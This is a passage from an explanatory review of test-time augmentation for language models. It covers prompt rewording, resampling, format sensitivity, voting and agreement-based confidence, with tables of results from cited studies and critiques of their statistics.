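| Flowers | 67.4% | 66.1% | 68.3% |
| Textures | 44.4% | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 63.5% | 64.4% | 64.9% |

The templates gave about two thirds of MTA's average gain with almost no extra computation per image. But the satellite images account for about half of that gain, and accuracy fell slightly on four datasets. Across seven versions of CLIP, the average gain ranged from 0.6 to 2.3 points.

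The content of the phrases matters more than their number. Average accuracy was 67.4% with 16 descriptions of each class written by a language model, although the 80 templates still did better on ImageNet. These descriptions are more than rewordings because they give CLIP information about what a class looks like. Liu and colleagues also wrote 50 descriptions of their own for each class. Giving less weight to those with unusual similarity scores raised average accuracy from 68.6% to 69.3%, while relying on the best-matching description left it at 68.6%.

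### Rewording a question or resampling the answer

With a language model, the question takes the place of the image, and a rewording or a new layout takes the place of a flip or crop. If r₁ to r_M are the rewordings of a question q, the averaged probability of answer a is

$$\bar p(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p\big(a \mid r_m(q)\big)$$

Many commercial models return only text, so in practice users often count votes instead.

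A language model can also give different answers to an unchanged prompt, because the software usually picks each word at random from the model's probabilities. Self-consistency, a popular method, samples several chains of reasoning for one prompt and takes a vote on the answer. *Best-of-∞* (2025) treats this as sampling from a single answer distribution, p(a | q), so more samples only give a better estimate of the most probable answer. If that answer is wrong, a large enough vote will still select it. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that more samples do not guarantee a better vote. Rewording the prompt, unlike drawing more samples, changes the distribution.

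Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, asked GPT-3 whether the rapper Jay-Z would reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is much younger. GPT-3 wrongly answered "no" with a probability of 92%. Four rewordings produced "yes" at 83%, "no" at 97%, "yes" at 94% and "no" at 95%. Resampling the original question would keep giving "no" about 92% of the time. Averaging over all five wordings still favors "no", but at only about 61%, if the remaining probability in each case belongs to the other answer.

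### How much format changes accuracy

In the best-known measurement, Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that spacing, separators and capital letters alone could change accuracy by up to 76 points on one collection of tasks. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found shifts of up to 30 points from changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that more capable models are less sensitive to format, but still affected by it.

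Some of these differences could be sampling noise, and few studies check for it. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) ran 17 prompts three times each on thermodynamics questions. Mean accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, while random variation shifted each prompt's three-run mean by about 3 points. With that much noise, 17 equally good prompts would typically span about 11 points, so part of the 18-point range reflects real differences between the prompts.

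Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten small open models, with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, on 500 examples from each of five benchmarks. They compared four versions of each prompt: a paraphrase, reordered instructions, a different framing, and one with three worked examples added. These are the gaps between the best and worst version, in percentage points, for five of the models:

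| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.6 | 37.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 91.6 | 56.8 |

Larger models were not reliably steadier across formats. DeepSeek's gap of 91.6 points looks suspicious, because it means that the worst accuracy was at most 8.4% on a sentiment task with two possible answers, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The scoring software probably failed to recognise many of the answers.

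Karmakar and Chatterjee found that kind of failure in another test. When a fifth prompt version asked five of the models to reason before answering, average accuracy on the science questions appeared to fall from 80% to 14% because the software read only the first character of each response. Searching the same responses for the final answer raised the score to 76%. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which covers 140,000 responses from four models, also found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether software could extract an answer.

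The required output format may matter less than early studies suggested. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites an analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and another study in which most closed models lost little or no performance when required to give structured answers.

### Voting over rewordings

In *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation*, Lu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) applied the image procedure to text almost unchanged. They took a trained classifier that labels online comments as toxic or not with 92.3% accuracy, and averaged its logits over each comment and its altered copies.

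| Copies added to the original | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| One | No significant gain |
| Four, each altered by a different method | No significant gain |
| Four, all altered by the same method | +0.6 to +0.9 |
| Sixteen, four from each of four methods | +0.8 to +1.0 |

These copies had words inserted, deleted or replaced. Changing individual characters never helped, perhaps because it turns a word into one the classifier does not recognise. Lu and colleagues attribute the gain from four copies to the copies agreeing more often on corrections than on new errors (overlap of 0.51 against 0.23). This doesn't explain why four copies from different methods failed. Their significance tests also treat overlapping samples of one test set as separate trials, as do those in the image study that two of them worked on. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) keeps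 the same procedure but has a language model write the copies.

*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) reports the closest test on recent language models. They used 400 questions from each of six benchmarks, covering mathematics, academic subjects, questions about images, and film reviews. They had Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, reword each question two, four or six times in one call and answer every version, then took a vote over the answers. They used separate questions to choose the number of versions for each benchmark. Compared with a single answer, accuracy rose by 1.8 points with rewordings (95% interval 0.9 to 2.7), 1.25 with added typing errors and 0.9 with resampling.

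They repeated the test on multilingual multiple-choice questions with larger models of the same family:

| Method | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 79.75% | 85.50% | 88.25% |
| Resampling one prompt | 81.00% | 86.75% | 88.25% |
| Typing errors | 81.25% | 86.75% | 87.00% |
| Rewordings | 82.50% | 87.50% | 88.50% |

Rewording the prompt helped Opus answer one more question in 400 correctly. A single answer from Sonnet was more accurate than Haiku's vote across reworded prompts, just as a larger image classifier without augmentation did better than a smaller one with it.

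Some of the smaller differences are probably chance. Kozodoi and colleagues settled ties at random, and they chose to sample two answers per question for Haiku's resampling on these questions. If the two answers agree, the vote changes nothing, and if only one is right, a random pick is correct half the time, so the expected accuracy is the same as with one answer. Unless the software failed to read some answers, Haiku's gain of 1.25 points from resampling was luck, and it is nearly as large as the further 1.5 points from rewording.

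The same arithmetic applies to the questions with images, where two rewordings raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.1%. A vote between two answers cannot be expected to be more accurate than the two answers are on average, so either the reworded questions were easier to answer or this gain was also due to chance. Answering one reworded question once would help show whether the gain came from clearer wording or from voting.

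Across all six benchmarks, rewording beat resampling by about 0.9 points, or 21 questions in 2,400. The team reports the difference as significant at the 5% level. This is reasonable evidence that rewording has a small advantage for Haiku, but it isn't evidence of an advantage for stronger models.

### Agreement between rewordings as confidence

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, used the share of rewordings that give the winning answer as its confidence. This is the text version of the method in *Just rotate it!* (Pitas and Arbel, 2024), with a simpler justification. Suppose answer A leads answer B by m logits on average, and rewording adds random noise ε to that lead. If the noise follows a standard logistic distribution, then

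$$\Pr(m+\varepsilon>0)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

which is the softmax probability of A when there are two answers. The share of votes would then recover the model's hidden probability. If rewording adds more noise than this, the share is closer to one half.

They tested Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models on multiple-choice science questions, with ten rewordings of each. These are Mistral's results on ARC-Challenge, one of the three question sets:

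| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, with its probability | 74.2% | 0.252 | 0.503 | 0.741 |
| Several answers to one wording | 74.6% | 0.272 | 0.511 | 0.600 |
| Ten longer rewordings | 60.2% | 0.133 | 0.509 | 0.847 |

Agreement between rewordings had a higher AUROC than the single-pass probability in all nine combinations of model and dataset, the opposite of Kalita and Singh's result for images. However, the comparison favours rewording because it uses the best of four rewording styles for each combination and the two methods score different answers. Rewording lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points in eight of the nine combinations. If the rewordings disagree on many of the new errors, those errors are easy to flag, which raises the AUROC without making the system more useful. The single pass had a better Brier score, which also reflects accuracy,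 in seven of the nine combinations.

Gao and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the answer to the original question and using the copies only to rate it. With y₀ for that answer and yᵢ for the answer to copy i, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, s(y_0,y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i}$$

Here s measures the similarity of two answers, and wᵢ measures the similarity of the reworded question to the original, so a distant paraphrase counts for less. If two answers match the original answer and a third does not, equal weights give a confidence of 0.67. With weights of 0.9 and 0.8 for the matching answers and 0.3 for the other, the confidence is 0.85.

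Besides paraphrases, Gao and colleagues tried adding meaningless characters and changing the system message, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. On five models of the time, including GPT-4, they cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by about half on average compared with earlier methods. Part of the reduction came from a higher sampling temperature, which makes the answers more varied. They used 30 labelled examples per task to choose the temperature and the type of alteration.

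### Where the analogy weakens

As with test-time augmentation, all the answers come from the same weights, so their errors are correlated. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), repeated calls with the same prompt agreed almost completely (a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), so voting could add little. Rewording the prompt increases the variety only somewhat. Haiku's answers differed on 22.8% of questions when the same prompt was resampled and 27.4% when it was reworded.

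Returns also diminish quickly. Gao and colleagues saw little improvement beyond about five copies, and Kozodoi and colleagues found the best accuracy on mathematics problems at five rewordings. Resampling kept improving up to ten answers, at which point it was nearly as accurate as rewording. Compute rises in proportion to the number of answers, and writing the rewordings takes one more call.

The symmetry argument for augmenting images does not apply to rewording prompts. Mirroring a photograph twice restores it exactly, but rewording a sentence twice rarely restores the original. Rewordings therefore do not form a group, and there is no reason to expect the model's paraphrases to be distributed like the questions people ask. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question is an exception. The 24 reorderings of four options form a group, and the user can map each chosen letter back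 to the original option.

A rewording can also change the question. One of Yang and colleagues' examples asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the options include saliva, stomach enzymes and intestinal enzymes. The longer rewording asks which organ starts the process "through enzyme secretion", which favours the enzyme options over saliva. The model that wrote the rewordings was not given the options. Kozodoi and colleagues gave their model the options and instructed it to preserve the meaning, which may be one reason accuracy rose in their experiment.

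Image networks are usually trained on a known set of crops and flips, which users can take as a starting point for a test-time policy. Lu and colleagues point out that text has no such standard set, because whether a change preserves the label often depends on the task. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) describes a method that is closer to training augmentation and uses matched multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in and open versions of each question.

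Free-form answers are also difficult to count, because majority voting works only where answers can match exactly, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes. "Paris" and "the French capital" should count as one answer, while "1912" and "1921" should count as two, even if the sentences around them are similar. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that a separate model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another usually compared answers better than general text similarity did. However, that model's mistakes then affect the confidence score.

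### Which image findings carry over

The easiest finding to reproduce has been that unfamiliar copies can lower accuracy. Typing errors lowered Opus's accuracy by 1.25 points but helped the two smaller models. When Kozodoi and colleagues altered both the question and its image in every copy, Haiku's accuracy fell to 65.1%, one point below a single answer. Each of these losses amounts to only four or five questions, but the 6- to 14-point drops in Yang and colleagues' experiment are too consistent to be chance.

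Averaging can also make a well-calibrated language model underconfident, at least when the user resamples one prompt. Wang and Zhang asked models to state a confidence with each answer, then averaged it over five samples. Qwen3-4B was badly overconfident on difficult questions, and averaging lowered its ECE from 0.643 to 0.319. On questions that GPT-5-mini answered correctly about 95% of the time, averaging raised its ECE from 0.010 to 0.108. Rewording the prompt should have the same effect, since it makes answers differ more often, but Wang and Zhang did not test it. None of these studies included a test of refitting a temperature after averaging, the remedy that works for images.

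Whether agreement beats a single pass depends on how the user asks for the confidence. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods, using Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. These are average AUROCs over three sets of free-form questions:

| Method | Answers sampled | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in one answer | 1 | 0.722 |
| Stated confidence in several candidate answers | 1 | 0.771 |
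| Agreement between rewordings (SPUQ) | 5 | 0.776 |
| Agreement between resampled answers, best method | 5 | 0.783 |
| Candidate confidences, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.825 |

The second method makes the model list alternatives, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to one. With a single response, it nearly matched SPUQ, and with GPT-5-mini it did better on all three datasets. Rewording also had no clear advantage over resampling. It beat the best resampling method in 6 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

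The highest score came from averaging confidence instead of measuring agreement, as in Kalita and Singh's experiments on CIFAR-10. SteerConf did about as well (0.826) by combining the confidences that the model states under different prompts. Those prompts vary how cautiously the model is asked to judge itself, so the result does not show that rewording the question would add anything to averaged confidence.
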